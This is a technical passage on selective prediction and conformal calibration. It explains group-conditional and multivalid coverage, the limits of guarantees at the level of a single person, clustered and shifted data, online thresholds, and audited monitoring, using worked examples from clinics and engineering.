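| True state | Patients | Told "ill" | Told "healthy" | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 700 | 50 | 250 |
| Healthy | 9,000 | 450 | 7,650 | 900 |

Both rows meet the target exactly, with 5% of the ill and 5% of the healthy patients receiving a wrong answer. But of the 1,150 patients told they are ill, 450 are healthy, an error rate of 39%. Among those told they are healthy, the error rate is 0.6%. A doctor deciding whether to treat on a positive answer needs the error rate for positive answers. The operator can bound this rate by grouping patients by the system's answer, which is available when the system decides whether to release it.

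When there are many possible labels, some have too few calibration cases to set their own threshold. Liu and colleagues pool labels that are similarly difficult for the model and calibrate each cluster separately. This bounds the average miss rate in a cluster, but not the miss rate for each label in it. For the biographies and the voices, two clusters gave the smallest gap in set size between women and men. More clusters left less data for each threshold, and the gap grew again.

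## Overlapping groups and the limit at the individual

Separate calibration assumes that each case belongs to exactly one group, but real patients belong to many. An 80-year-old woman at the small clinic belongs to the groups of clinic patients, women and people over 75, and the operator may want to keep the error per answer at or below 5% in each of them.

### Two groups, two thresholds

Suppose separate calibration sets a threshold of 0.95 for clinic patients and 0.80 for patients over 75. If an 80-year-old clinic patient has a score of 0.88, the clinic rule abstains and the age rule answers.

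The cautious choice is to apply the stricter threshold to anyone in both groups. This controls the error per case, because the system answers only cases that each group's own threshold would also have accepted, but it doesn't control the error per answer. In the invented example below, the clinic's threshold has to be 0.95 because of its younger patients, while the model is very accurate for its older ones.

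| Over-75s | Errors / answers, threshold 0.80 for all | Errors / answers, threshold 0.95 at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 40 / 400 | 40 / 400 |
| Clinic | 6 / 600 | 1 / 100 |
| Total | 46 / 1,000 (4.6%) | 41 / 500 (8.2%) |

The stricter rule removes five errors and 495 right answers, and the over-75s now exceed the 5% target.

For prediction sets, Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed an equivalent of the cautious choice, which is to include every label that appears in the set for any of the person's groups. Adding labels never causes a miss, so coverage stays at or above the target in every group. However, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that these sets are too large and that more data does not fix this.

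Another solution is to split the population into non-overlapping cells, such as women over 75 at the clinic, and calibrate on each cell separately. If the error per answer is at most 5% in every cell, it is at most 5% in every group made up of those cells. But the number of cells doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes give 1,024 cells, so 2,000 calibration cases provide about two per cell. Certifying a 5% target at $\delta$ = 5% takes at least 59 error-free answers in each cell, or more than 60,000 in total. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, treat this split as the baseline to improve on.

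### One correction for each group

Most of those methods control the coverage of prediction sets. As before, let $r(x,y)$ measure how badly label $y$ fits case $x$, and let the set contain every label with $r(x,y) \le c(x)$. The cut-off $c(x)$ may now differ from person to person. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, start from any initial cut-off $c_0(x)$ and add one correction for each group the person belongs to:

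$$c(x) = c_0(x) + \sum_{g\,:\,x \in g} \lambda_g.$$

Their first method, BatchGCP, chooses the corrections by quantile regression, which minimises the average "pinball loss" over the calibration cases. For 90% coverage, this loss is $0.9d$ when the true label's score is a distance $d$ above the cut-off and $0.1d$ when it is $d$ below.

Raising $\lambda_g$ slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 times the increase for every missed label in group $g$ and raises it by 0.1 times the increase for every covered one. These effects cancel when the sets miss exactly 10% of the group's labels. Because each group has its own correction, they cancel in every group at the minimum, even if the groups overlap. The ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups, so the method fits 20 corrections instead of 1,024 cut-offs. It doesn't guarantee coverage in an overlap, such as over-75s at the clinic, unless the operator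 lists that overlap as another group.

The balance would be exact if the operator knew the whole population. With $n$ independent calibration cases, $k$ groups and a coverage target $q$, the coverage in every group differs from $q$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{24\,\rho\, b\, q'}{P(g)}}\left(\frac{\ln\big(\pi^2b^2/(3\delta)\big) + k\ln(1+2n)}{2n}\right)^{1/4}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set. Here $q'$ is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, $b$ is a whole number that bounds the size of the corrections, and $\rho$ limits how tightly the scores, which lie between 0 and 1, can cluster. The theorem therefore needs a smoothness assumption that ordinary conformal prediction does not. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound takes about sixteen times as much data.

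### Coverage at each cut-off

A method could reach 90% coverage in every group by picking 90% of people at random, giving them every possible label, and giving everyone else an empty set. Bastani and colleagues use this example to argue for a stronger requirement, multivalid coverage:

$$P\big(Y \in \text{set} \mid X \in g,\ c(X) = v\big) = q \quad\text{for every group } g \text{ and cut-off } v.$$

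It excludes the trick because the full sets and the empty ones have different cut-offs, and neither kind has 90% coverage.

BatchMVP, the second method from Jung and colleagues, is designed to do this. It rounds the cut-offs to a grid and finds the pair of group and cut-off with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by how common the pair is. It shifts the cut-off for those cases to correct the error, then repeats. Each shift reduces the pinball loss, so the process must end. When it does, the coverage error for a pair is at most $\sqrt{\tau/P(g,v)}$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance the operator sets and $P(g,v)$ is the share of cases in the pair.

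This bound also holds for new cases with high probability, but the sample size the theorem requires grows roughly as $1/\tau^6$. With 20 groups, the theorem requires more than $10^{28}$ calibration cases to get within 5 percentage points for a pair that makes up 10% of cases. Jung and colleagues note that the algorithm stops far sooner in practice than in this worst case.

In their synthetic test, with 20 overlapping groups, 15,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, BatchMVP stopped after an average of 46 rounds. Its coverage was within about 1 point of the target in every group, and BatchGCP's was even closer. A single cut-off covered too few labels in the noisy groups and too many in the others, and the method of Foygel Barber and colleagues covered too many in nearly all groups. The pattern was similar when they predicted incomes from 2018 US census data, with groups defined by race and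 sex.

### A class of population shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, treat group coverage as one point on a scale. Coverage of $1-\alpha$ at every feature value $x$ is equivalent to

$$E\Big[w(X)\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in \text{set}\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0 \quad\text{for every function } w.$$

Their method requires this only for the functions in a class $\mathcal F$ that the operator chooses. The condition is ordinary average coverage if $\mathcal F$ contains only constants, and coverage within each group if $\mathcal F$ contains all weighted sums of group indicators.

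A non-negative $w$ also describes a change in the population, in which people with features $x$ become more common in proportion to $w(x)$. The sets keep their coverage under every such shift in $\mathcal F$, as long as the relation between features and labels stays the same. With indicators for the hospital and the clinic, for example, the sets keep their coverage under any change in the clinic's share of patients.

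The method uses the same quantile regression as BatchGCP but includes the next case. For each candidate label, it adds that label's score to the $n$ calibration scores, fits the cut-off to all $n+1$, and keeps the label if its score is at or below the fitted cut-off. When the candidate is the true label, the fit treats all $n+1$ cases alike, so the next case is no more likely to be a miss than the others in its groups. For $k$ groups and independent draws, this gives

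$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in \text{set} \mid X \in g\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{k}{(n+1)\,P(g)}.$$

A randomised version has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$. Without randomisation, with 2,000 calibration cases, four groups and a 90% target, coverage for the clinic, which has 10% of the patients, is between 90% and 92%. These figures are averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still leave a group below 90%.

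The method takes extra computing time because the fit depends on each new case. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the sets were much larger than necessary in its tests, and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee. For very flexible classes, the method cannot achieve exact coverage, so it estimates the coverage it achieves under a given shift.

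Gibbs and colleagues report that plain quantile regression, as in BatchGCP, can fall well short of its target coverage even with fairly large samples. This is compatible with the good results of Jung and colleagues, because fitting $k$ corrections to $n$ cases lowers coverage by an amount on the order of $k/n$. That loss is negligible for 20 corrections and 15,000 cases, but not for 20 corrections and 200 cases.

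Deng and colleagues obtain a high-probability guarantee in a different way. They first build a separate set predictor for each group. They then run a multi-group learning algorithm on fresh data to combine these into one predictor whose loss in every group is close to that of the best candidate for that group. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The extra miss rate in a group with $n_g$ fresh cases is on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(k^2/\delta)/n_g}$, without any smoothness assumption. However, this loss does not penalize large sets. If all groups use the same score, the widest sets have the fewest misses in every group, so the algorithm could give everyone the widest sets.

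The next table applies each theorem to the synthetic test of Jung and colleagues, where each group contains half of the cases. It uses $\delta$ = 5% and the most favourable values of $\rho$ and $b$.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Assumptions | Largest deviation from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchGCP | high probability | independent draws, smooth scores | no useful limit |
| BatchMVP | high probability, at each cut-off | independent draws, smooth scores | no useful limit |
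| Gibbs and colleagues | average | independent draws | 0.3 points, upwards only |
| Deng and colleagues | high probability | independent draws | a multiple of 3.5 points, downwards |

For BatchGCP, the formula gives 190 percentage points, although the observed coverage was almost perfect. Operators who use BatchGCP need a separate test set to show that it worked.

### From coverage to errors among answers

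None of these methods controls the error per answer within a group. Even under multivalid coverage, people with the same cut-off can receive sets of different sizes, and the misses may be concentrated in the sets that contain only one label. A system that gives single answers cannot avoid errors by enlarging a set, so it may have no threshold at which a group's error is below 5%.

Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, deal with abstention directly, for yes-or-no questions. A predictor $h(x)$ estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The system answers yes if $h(x) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, answers no if $h(x) \le \varepsilon$, and otherwise abstains. They want it to meet two conditions:

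1. The error per case over the whole population is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. For every group $g$, the probability that a case belongs to $g$ and the system abstains is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than under the best benchmark rule for that group.

A benchmark rule combines two simple classifiers, such as small decision trees. One produces no false positives and the other produces no false negatives. The rule answers only where they agree, so it never errs, and the remaining question is how often it must abstain.

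The theorem says that the system meets both conditions if $h$ has two properties. The first is multiaccuracy. For every group $g$ and every simple classifier $u$,

$$\Big|E\big[\mathbf{1}\{X \in g\}\,u(X)\,(Y - h(X))\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon^2/8.$$

The second is calibration over the whole population. Among cases with the same $h(x)$, the share whose answer is yes must differ from $h(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ on average.

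Multiaccuracy limits abstention. Suppose a benchmark classifier is always right when it predicts yes. On the cases in group $g$ where it predicts yes, every true answer is yes, so $h$ must average nearly 1. Then $h$ must exceed $1-\varepsilon$ on most of these cases, and the system answers them. Calibration limits errors, because only a small fraction of the cases with $h(x) \ge 1-\varepsilon$ can have the true answer no.

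The accuracy condition covers the whole population, so the fairness in the title is about who gets an answer. For a single group, the condition implies only that the error per case is at most $\varepsilon/P(g)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and a clinic has 10% of the patients, the clinic's limit is 50%, and its abstention rate may also be 50 points higher than the benchmark's. Lowering the clinic's limit to 5% would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5%. The system could then answer only when $h$ is at least 99.5% or at most 0.5%, and both properties would have to hold to within about three parts in a million. Even then, the error per answer could exceed 5% if the system seldom answered clinic patients.

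A stronger property, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group. The error rate among a group's answered cases is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the calibration tolerance divided by the share of all cases that are both in that group and answered.

Casacuberta and Kanade use multicalibration for their other main result, a selective omnipredictor, which is a single predictor that the operator can adapt to many penalties for errors and abstentions without retraining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining, the system abstains when $h(x)$ is between 10% and 90%. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3 when the true answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the range becomes 12.5% to 75%. For each set of penalties, the adapted predictor does nearly as well as the best rule in a benchmark class. Accuracy still needs a separate check, because *Multigroup Fairness and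 Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an ordinary omnipredictor, without abstention, need not even be right on average.

The experiments all use synthetic data. With a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining, one run of the omnipredictor answered 22% of cases and got 4.5% of those wrong, for an average loss of 0.088. A decision tree trained for that penalty answered 2.3% of cases and had an average loss of 0.098. Both were only slightly better than abstaining on every case, which would have given a loss of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2, the omnipredictor improved more, with an average loss of 0.139 compared with 0.194 for the tree.

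For the group version, Casacuberta and Kanade generated ten random, overlapping groups in each of three runs. With $\varepsilon$ = 20%, the system answered 91% to 98% of the cases in each group and got 6% to 16% of those answers wrong. Separate conformal predictors for each group had similar error rates. Each group contained at most about a fifth of all cases, so the theorem's limit on its error per case was close to 100%. The experiments show that the algorithm runs and gives reasonable results, but they do not test whether it protects a group on which the model performs poorly.

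The reported benefit of multicalibration also looks overstated. In two further runs, it cut the mean squared error of the probabilities to 0.011 or less in every group. But a wrong answer given at 80% confidence or more has a squared error of at least 0.64, so the 6% to 16% of answers that were wrong would alone bring the mean above 0.03. The low figures were probably measured on the data used for fitting.

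### Testing one threshold on every group

An operator who wants to certify the error per answer in each group can more simply run Learn then Test with every group's target as a requirement on one shared threshold. As with the minimum acceptance rate, whether the threshold passes depends on the largest p-value, and the operator does not have to correct for the number of requirements. The groups may overlap, because the argument does not assume they are disjoint.

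Suppose the operator of the system in the 2,000-case table wants to protect women and people over 75, wherever they are treated. The counts for these two groups are new.

| Threshold | Everyone: errors / answers | Women | Over-75s | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 / 600 | 3 / 300 | 2 / 180 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 20 / 1,000 | 11 / 500 | 7 / 300 | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 49 / 1,400 | 23 / 700 | 21 / 420 | above 50% |

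Fixed-sequence testing at $\delta$ = 5% passes the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 and stops at 0.80, so 0.90 is chosen. With probability at least 95%, this threshold meets the target for patients overall, for women and for over-75s. The model gives 400 fewer answers than it would under the overall certificate at 0.80, and most of those answers would have gone to younger patients, for whom it is more accurate.

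The operator can recover many of those answers by testing more flexible rules. One rule might use a threshold of 0.90 for over-75s and 0.80 for everyone else, which gives 1,280 answers. The rule may come from quantile regression or guesswork, as long as the operator fixes it before looking at the calibration data. It then has to pass the test in every group, because a stricter threshold for one group can raise the error per answer in another.

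However, each extra group adds a test that a threshold can fail. If the operator also lists the clinic, which already failed its own test at 0.95, no threshold passes.

### Why the groups cannot shrink to a person

It is tempting to keep adding groups until each contains one kind of person. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes validity at every feature value as very strong and hard to ensure in practice. In general it is impossible, except in a useless form. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman published a version for numerical outcomes in 2014. For selective prediction, the argument has four premises:

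1. The calibration set consists of $n$ independent draws.
2. The features are continuous, so no exact combination of values has positive probability. Blood pressure, weight and exact age together are close to this.
3. The guarantee holds for every distribution of features and labels.
4. It holds at almost every feature value: given $X = x$, the probability that the system answers and is wrong is at most $\alpha$.

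Therefore, at almost every $x$, the system answers with probability at most $\alpha$ over the draw of the calibration set, even if the model is always right.

To see why, take a population on which the model never errs, and a tiny region around some $x$ that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases. A second population is identical except that the model is always wrong inside the region. The probability that any of the $n$ calibration cases falls in the region is at most $n\varepsilon$. If none does, the calibration data look the same for both populations, so the system must behave the same way on both.

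In the second population, every answer inside the region is wrong, so by premise 4 the system answers there with probability at most $\alpha$. In the first population, it therefore answers there with probability at most $\alpha + n\varepsilon$. With 2,000 calibration cases, a 5% target and a region that contains one case in a million, this bound is 5.2%. We can make the region as small as we like, which brings the bound as close to 5% as we like.

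The same argument applies to a certificate. If the system must have an error of at most 5% at every $x$ it answers, except with probability $\delta$, then its chance of answering at $x$ is at most $\delta$. Better models and larger calibration sets do not raise this limit, because a smaller region always exists.

Vovk's result implies that a prediction set must contain any given label, however implausible, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every $x$. For numerical outcomes, Lei and Wasserman showed that the sets must become infinitely wide.

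In 2021, Foygel Barber and colleagues studied the weaker guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage in every group, whatever its shape, that contains at least a share $w$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use prediction sets that miss at most $\alpha w$ of all labels. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, the sets miss at most $\alpha$ of its labels. For 90% coverage in every group with at least 10% of the population, this method needs 99% overall coverage. They proved that, with continuous features, no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

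Limiting the family of groups helps. Deng and colleagues credit Foygel Barber and colleagues with showing that the decisive condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For age ranges the VC dimension is 2, because no range contains the youngest and oldest of three people but not the one between them. If the groups can have any shape, the VC dimension is infinite, and there is always a large group that contains none of the calibration cases.

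### What assumptions buy

If the features take only a few values, each value is a group with positive probability, and calibrating each group separately works when there is enough data. With continuous features, a guarantee at each $x$ needs an assumption about values that do not appear in the data.

The mildest assumption is smoothness. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that moving by up to 0.1 in all features at once changes the chance of an error by at most 1 percentage point. The operator can divide the feature space into cells of width 0.1 and certify each cell at 4%, which limits the error to 5% at every point. At $\delta$ = 5%, each cell needs at least 74 error-free answers. One feature gives ten cells and a total of 740 answers, while six features give a million cells and a total of 74 million. Gibbs and colleagues note that methods that approximate coverage at each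 $x$ usually have only large-sample guarantees, which take effect slowly for the same reason.

The calibration data cannot confirm the assumption, since the error rate could spike in a region with no calibration cases. The justification has to come from knowledge of the subject, for example that a slightly higher blood pressure does not suddenly make an X-ray harder to read. A parametric model would need far less data if it were correctly specified, but it would be wrong in more ways if it were not.

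Another assumption is that a small group resembles a larger one that contains it. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence falls disproportionately on small subgroups. Its method decides such cases by consistency with the broader subgroups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. Small groups then get more answers, but a group also gets more errors if the model is unusually poor for it and there is too little data to show this.

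### What a patient can infer

Suppose the system is certified to have an error rate of at most 5% for clinic patients, for women and for people over 75, and all three certificates are true. An 80-year-old woman at the clinic belongs to all three groups, but her own answer could still have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Suppose that in a typical year 1,000 answers go to clinic patients and 400 to over-75s, and that 100 of these go to people in both groups. The 5% certificates allow an average of 50 errors for the clinic and 20 for the over-75s. All 20 errors for the over-75s could be among the 100 answers to older clinic patients, an error rate of 20%. If an older clinic patient knows nothing else that bears on the model's accuracy, 5% may still be a reasonable figure for her to use, but that is a judgement about how similar she is to other clinic patients. A rare condition or an unusual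 scan would be a reason not to use it.

The operator could list older clinic patients as a separate group, which might pass if the calibration set contained at least 59 answers for them. Passing would lower the limit from 20% to 5%, but the limit would still apply to the average over people in the group. Before relying on an answer, she or her doctor would benefit from asking which certified group that includes her is the narrowest, and how many calibration answers it contained.

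## Dependent data and changing populations

A certified error rate applies to cases like those in the calibration set. In a live service, some patients return for second scans, so the calibration cases may provide less information than the same number of cases from different patients. The patient population also changes from year to year, and the calibration set may no longer represent the people the system serves.

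### Two sampling assumptions

Average guarantees require only that the data be exchangeable, while the usual proofs for high-probability certificates require independent draws from the population the system will serve. Per-group guarantees require the corresponding condition to hold within each group.

The difference matters when conditions vary from day to day. Suppose a scanner breaks down on one day in five, and half of the system's answers are wrong on those days and none on other days. If the number of answers is the same every day, the long-run error rate is 10%. An operator calibrates on 1,000 answers from a single day. These are exchangeable with the next case from that day, so the average guarantee holds for that case. But there is an 80% chance that the scanner was working that day, in which case the operator sees no errors and certifies a 5% target. The certificate is then correct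 for that day but false for the long run, so the chance of issuing a false long-run certificate is 80%, although $\delta$ is 5%. If the next case comes from a different day, exchangeability fails and the average guarantee no longer holds either.

### A change in the mix

The population can also change when its mix of groups shifts, even if each group stays the same. The next table uses each group's error and acceptance rates at threshold 0.80, from the table of 2,000 cases, and varies only the share of cases from group B, the clinic.

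| Clinic's share of cases | Clinic's share of answers | Acceptance rate | Error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 70% | 3.5% |
| 31% | 24% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 59% | 50% | 59% | 7.4% |

The overall certificate is false for any mix beyond the middle row. Certificates for the separate groups would still hold, as they largely did in Salem and colleagues' language-model tests.

The acceptance rate falls as the clinic's share grows, and an operator can see this without labels. But the acceptance rate is an unreliable warning sign, because it would not change if the model began to make twice as many errors on clinic patients while their scores stayed the same.

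Whatever the change in population, the error per case exceeds the target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new populations, provided the next case is independent of the calibration set. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. When the clinic's share of cases goes from 10% to 31%, the distance is 21 percentage points, so a 5% guarantee weakens to 26%. The actual increase is much smaller, from 4.0% to 5.9% at threshold 0.70, which the average rule selected.

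### Several answers to one problem

Calibration cases often come in clusters, such as several images of one patient. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five versions of a language model attempt 500 competition mathematics problems, and collected 2,331 answers to 492 of them, or 4.74 answers per problem. The correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.45, where 0 means that answers to one problem are no more alike than answers to different problems, and 1 means that they are all right or all wrong. By a standard formula from survey sampling, this correlation multiplies the variance of the observed error rate by about $1 + 3.74 \times 0.45 = 2.7$. The 2,331 answers therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 870 independent answers would.

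The exact binomial bound does not account for this, so Lee and colleagues compared it with two corrections. The first keeps one randomly chosen answer per problem, computes the exact bound, and averages the bound over 5,000 such draws. The second divides both the number of answers and the number of errors by the average number of answers per answered problem, then applies the binomial formula, extended to fractional counts.

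The table gives nominal 95% upper bounds on the error per answer for three rules. Two solve the problem again several times and compare the results with the original answer. The third uses a reward model trained to score each step of a solution.

| The system answers if | Errors / answers | Problems | Uncorrected bound | One answer per problem | Scaled counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three new solutions all agree | 3 / 1,665 | 341 | 0.47% | 1.27% | 1.20% |
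| two new solutions agree before three disagree | 10 / 1,857 | 390 | 0.91% | 1.92% | 1.64% |
| the reward model's score is high enough | 16 / 1,724 | 418 | 1.41% | 2.46% | 2.14% |

With a target of 1.5%, all three rules pass before correction, but only the strictest passes after it. The published results use the uncorrected test and select the second rule on seven of 15 splits of the data. The error rate on held-out answers stayed below 1.5% on every split, which is encouraging, but the same problems appeared on both sides of five splits.

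In simulations, the uncorrected bound's coverage fell below the nominal 95% as the correlation rose, while the bound from one answer per problem maintained 95% coverage at every error rate tested. With scaled counts, a system whose error rate equalled the target wrongly passed at most 3.6% of the time, below the allowed 5%, for correlations from 0.45 to 1. Lee and colleagues do not claim that either correction works for clustered answers in general. However, keeping one answer per problem, chosen at random without looking at the labels, gives independent data if the problems are independent. The certificate then describes a population in which every answered problem counts equally.

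The correction could change the choice of threshold for the table of 2,000 cases. Suppose the cases are four images from each of 500 patients, and the system answers either all or none of a patient's images. At threshold 0.80, the scaled counts are 12.25 errors in 350 answers, and the upper bound rises from 4.4% to about 5.6%. The operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.90, where the bound is about 4.2%, and the system would answer 400 fewer cases.

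Clustered data also breaks the average guarantee. Suppose there are five patients with four images each, and the model gets either all or none of a patient's images right. If it makes no errors on these 20 images, conformal risk control computes $1/21$, or 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. But if the model fails on one patient in six overall, a sample of five patients will contain no errors 40% of the time, so the expected error per case for a new patient is $0.40 \times 1/6$, or 6.7%. Treating each patient as a single case fixes this. The loss is then the share of that patient's images that the system answers wrongly, and the computed value becomes $1/6$, which exceeds the target.

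A different problem arises when the training and calibration data share clusters. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings, using intervals with a 95% coverage target. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, a standard conformal method covered 96% of the readings from new engines. When they set aside random readings instead, coverage fell to 90% overall and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The model had trained on other readings from the same engines, so its calibration errors were smaller than its errors on new engines, and more readings from the same engines would not have corrected this.

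### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the operator knows how the population has changed, the old calibration cases may still be usable. Reweighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the features changes while the chance of each label, given the features, stays the same. Each calibration case receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

the density of its features in the new population divided by their density in the old one. For any threshold fixed in advance, the weighted average loss on old cases then estimates the average loss on new ones without bias.

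Suppose the clinic's share of cases rises from 10% to 50%. Each clinic case gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each hospital case a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

| Threshold | Weighted errors / answers | Error per answer in the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.8 / 511 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 28.9 / 822 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 80.6 / 1,222 | 6.6% |

Threshold 0.80 no longer meets the 5% target, and 0.90 appears to. But the clinic's 200 cases now carry half the total weight, so the estimates are less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

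$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which here is 720 instead of 2,000.

For the error per case, the weighted form of conformal risk control accepts a threshold if

$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)\,L_i A_i(t)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)} \le \alpha.$$

The next case's weight $w(x)$ replaces the extra 1. At a 5% target, the system must decline any case whose weight exceeds about 5.3% of the total calibration weight, even if it made no calibration errors. The method therefore handles cases unlike any in the calibration data by declining them.

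To obtain a certificate, the operator can randomly subsample the calibration set, keeping each case with probability proportional to its weight. The kept cases are independent draws from the new population, so the exact binomial test applies. In the example, this keeps all 200 clinic cases and about 200 of the 1,800 hospital cases. At threshold 0.90, about 164 answers remain, with about six errors, and the upper bound on the error rate is 7%. The operator would need more labels from the clinic to lower this bound.

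The methods above assume the weights are known. Operators often estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no new labels, and converting its probabilities into a density ratio. Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted conformal method with such estimates on seven engineering datasets. The method abstains by returning an infinitely wide interval. On six datasets with a moderate shift, where they also knew the exact weights, ordinary conformal intervals covered 91% of cases overall and 83% in the worst subgroup, against a 95% target. The weighted method covered 95% of the cases it answered overall and 92% in the worst subgroup. It abstained on 76% of cases in the dataset with an effective sample size of 7, and on at most 1% wherever that size was above 120. Exact weights did not reduce abstention (28%, against 26% with estimated weights), so the abstentions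 were due to small samples rather than errors in the weights.

Reweighting fails when the new cases lie outside the range of the old ones, because no calibration case can represent them. On five datasets of this kind, the method declined 98% of cases on average. In one, which involved predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the source data, it answered 3% of cases, and 33% of those intervals missed the true value. These misses were about 1% of all cases, below the 5% allowed. The usual guarantee for the weighted method permits this result because it limits the miss rate over all cases, and a declined case gets an infinite interval, which never misses.

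The method also fails, less visibly, when the relation between features and labels changes. An aging sensor gives the same readings for different pollution levels, and no weight computed from the readings can correct for that. Because the inputs still resemble earlier ones, the method keeps answering. On the two datasets with such a change, it declined 37% and 68% of cases and covered at least 95% of the rest, but no theorem guaranteed that coverage.

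### Adjusting the threshold as results arrive

Online methods assume nothing about how cases arise, and need feedback instead. Gibbs and Candès published the best-known one, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, describe it as gradient descent on the pinball loss from the previous section, one case at a time. The same idea can control the error per case of a selective predictor. After case $i$, the operator updates the threshold by

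$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \eta\,(e_i - \alpha),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the system answered and was wrong, 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 5% target and $\eta = 0.01$, each released error raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other case lowers it by 0.0005.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^T e_i = \alpha + \frac{t_{T+1} - t_1}{\eta T}.$$

If scores never exceed 1, the system declines every case when the threshold is above 1. It then makes no errors, so the threshold falls and can never exceed 1.0095. If the threshold starts at 0.80, the average error per case over the first $T$ cases is at most $\alpha + 21/T$. This bound is 7.1% for the first 1,000 cases and 5.2% for the first 10,000. It holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an adversary chooses.

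The guarantee covers only the average over the whole run. A service could satisfy it with no errors on 19 days and only errors on the twentieth. If the model suddenly starts failing on every case, the system can release 22 wrong answers before the threshold passes 1. The guarantee also does not limit the error per answer, as Kotte's experiment with an adaptive rule showed.

Ramalingam and colleagues extend the guarantee for prediction sets to overlapping groups. The cut-off is a sum of group corrections, as in BatchGCP, and each new label updates only the corrections for that case's groups. They prove that the cumulative gap between a group's misses and its target grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A group's average gap is its cumulative gap divided by its number of cases, so the bound on the average gap shrinks most slowly for small groups.

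### Bounds that stay valid when checked repeatedly

An operator who distrusts a long-run average may label a sample of recent cases every week and compute a new upper bound. If each bound has up to a 5% chance of failing and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 52 weekly bounds fails can be as high as 93%.

A time-uniform bound holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. One simple construction gives the $k$-th check a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, because these add up to at most $\delta$ however many checks there are. By the union bound, this works even if the true error rate changes between checks. With 400 labels per check and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin in Hoeffding's bound would be 6.1 percentage points if there were only one check and 11.7 for the 52nd check in a series. Tighter versions, called confidence sequences, are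 also valid when the operator looks at some labels before deciding how many to collect.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this type to decide whether a deployed model should continue running. At each step, the program requests labels for a random sample from a window of the most recent cases and computes an upper bound on the average loss in that window. If the bound is at or below the limit, the model continues, perhaps with minor recalibration. Otherwise, the program hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version of the model.

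They tested it with a 20% error limit, $\delta$ = 5%, and labels that arrived 50 steps late. On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the program had no safety violations, compared with seven for the same program without the bound, 14 for abstention based on uncertainty alone and 46 for a system that only raised alarms. The bound increased the operating cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units, where one retraining counts as 12. On a stream of pictures in changing styles, the bound cut violations from 11 to one.

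The window covers the recent past, so an abrupt change can cause harm before enough labels arrive. The bound also applies to all cases in the window, so an operator who cares about the error per answer should sample only from the answered cases.

### Random audits

Sampling from the deployed stream removes the need for old and new cases to be alike. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to power grids. Grid operators check whether the failure of any single line would overload another. Fully simulating every possible failure is slow, so they often use a quick approximate score and skip the failures that look harmless. In selective prediction terms, skipping a failure is like answering "safe", and simulating it is like abstaining.

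For each state of the grid, the method draws a random sample of the possible failures, without regard to their true outcomes, and simulates them. It then runs fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound, starting with the failures that score as safest. It skips the unsampled failures in the group that passes and simulates all the others.

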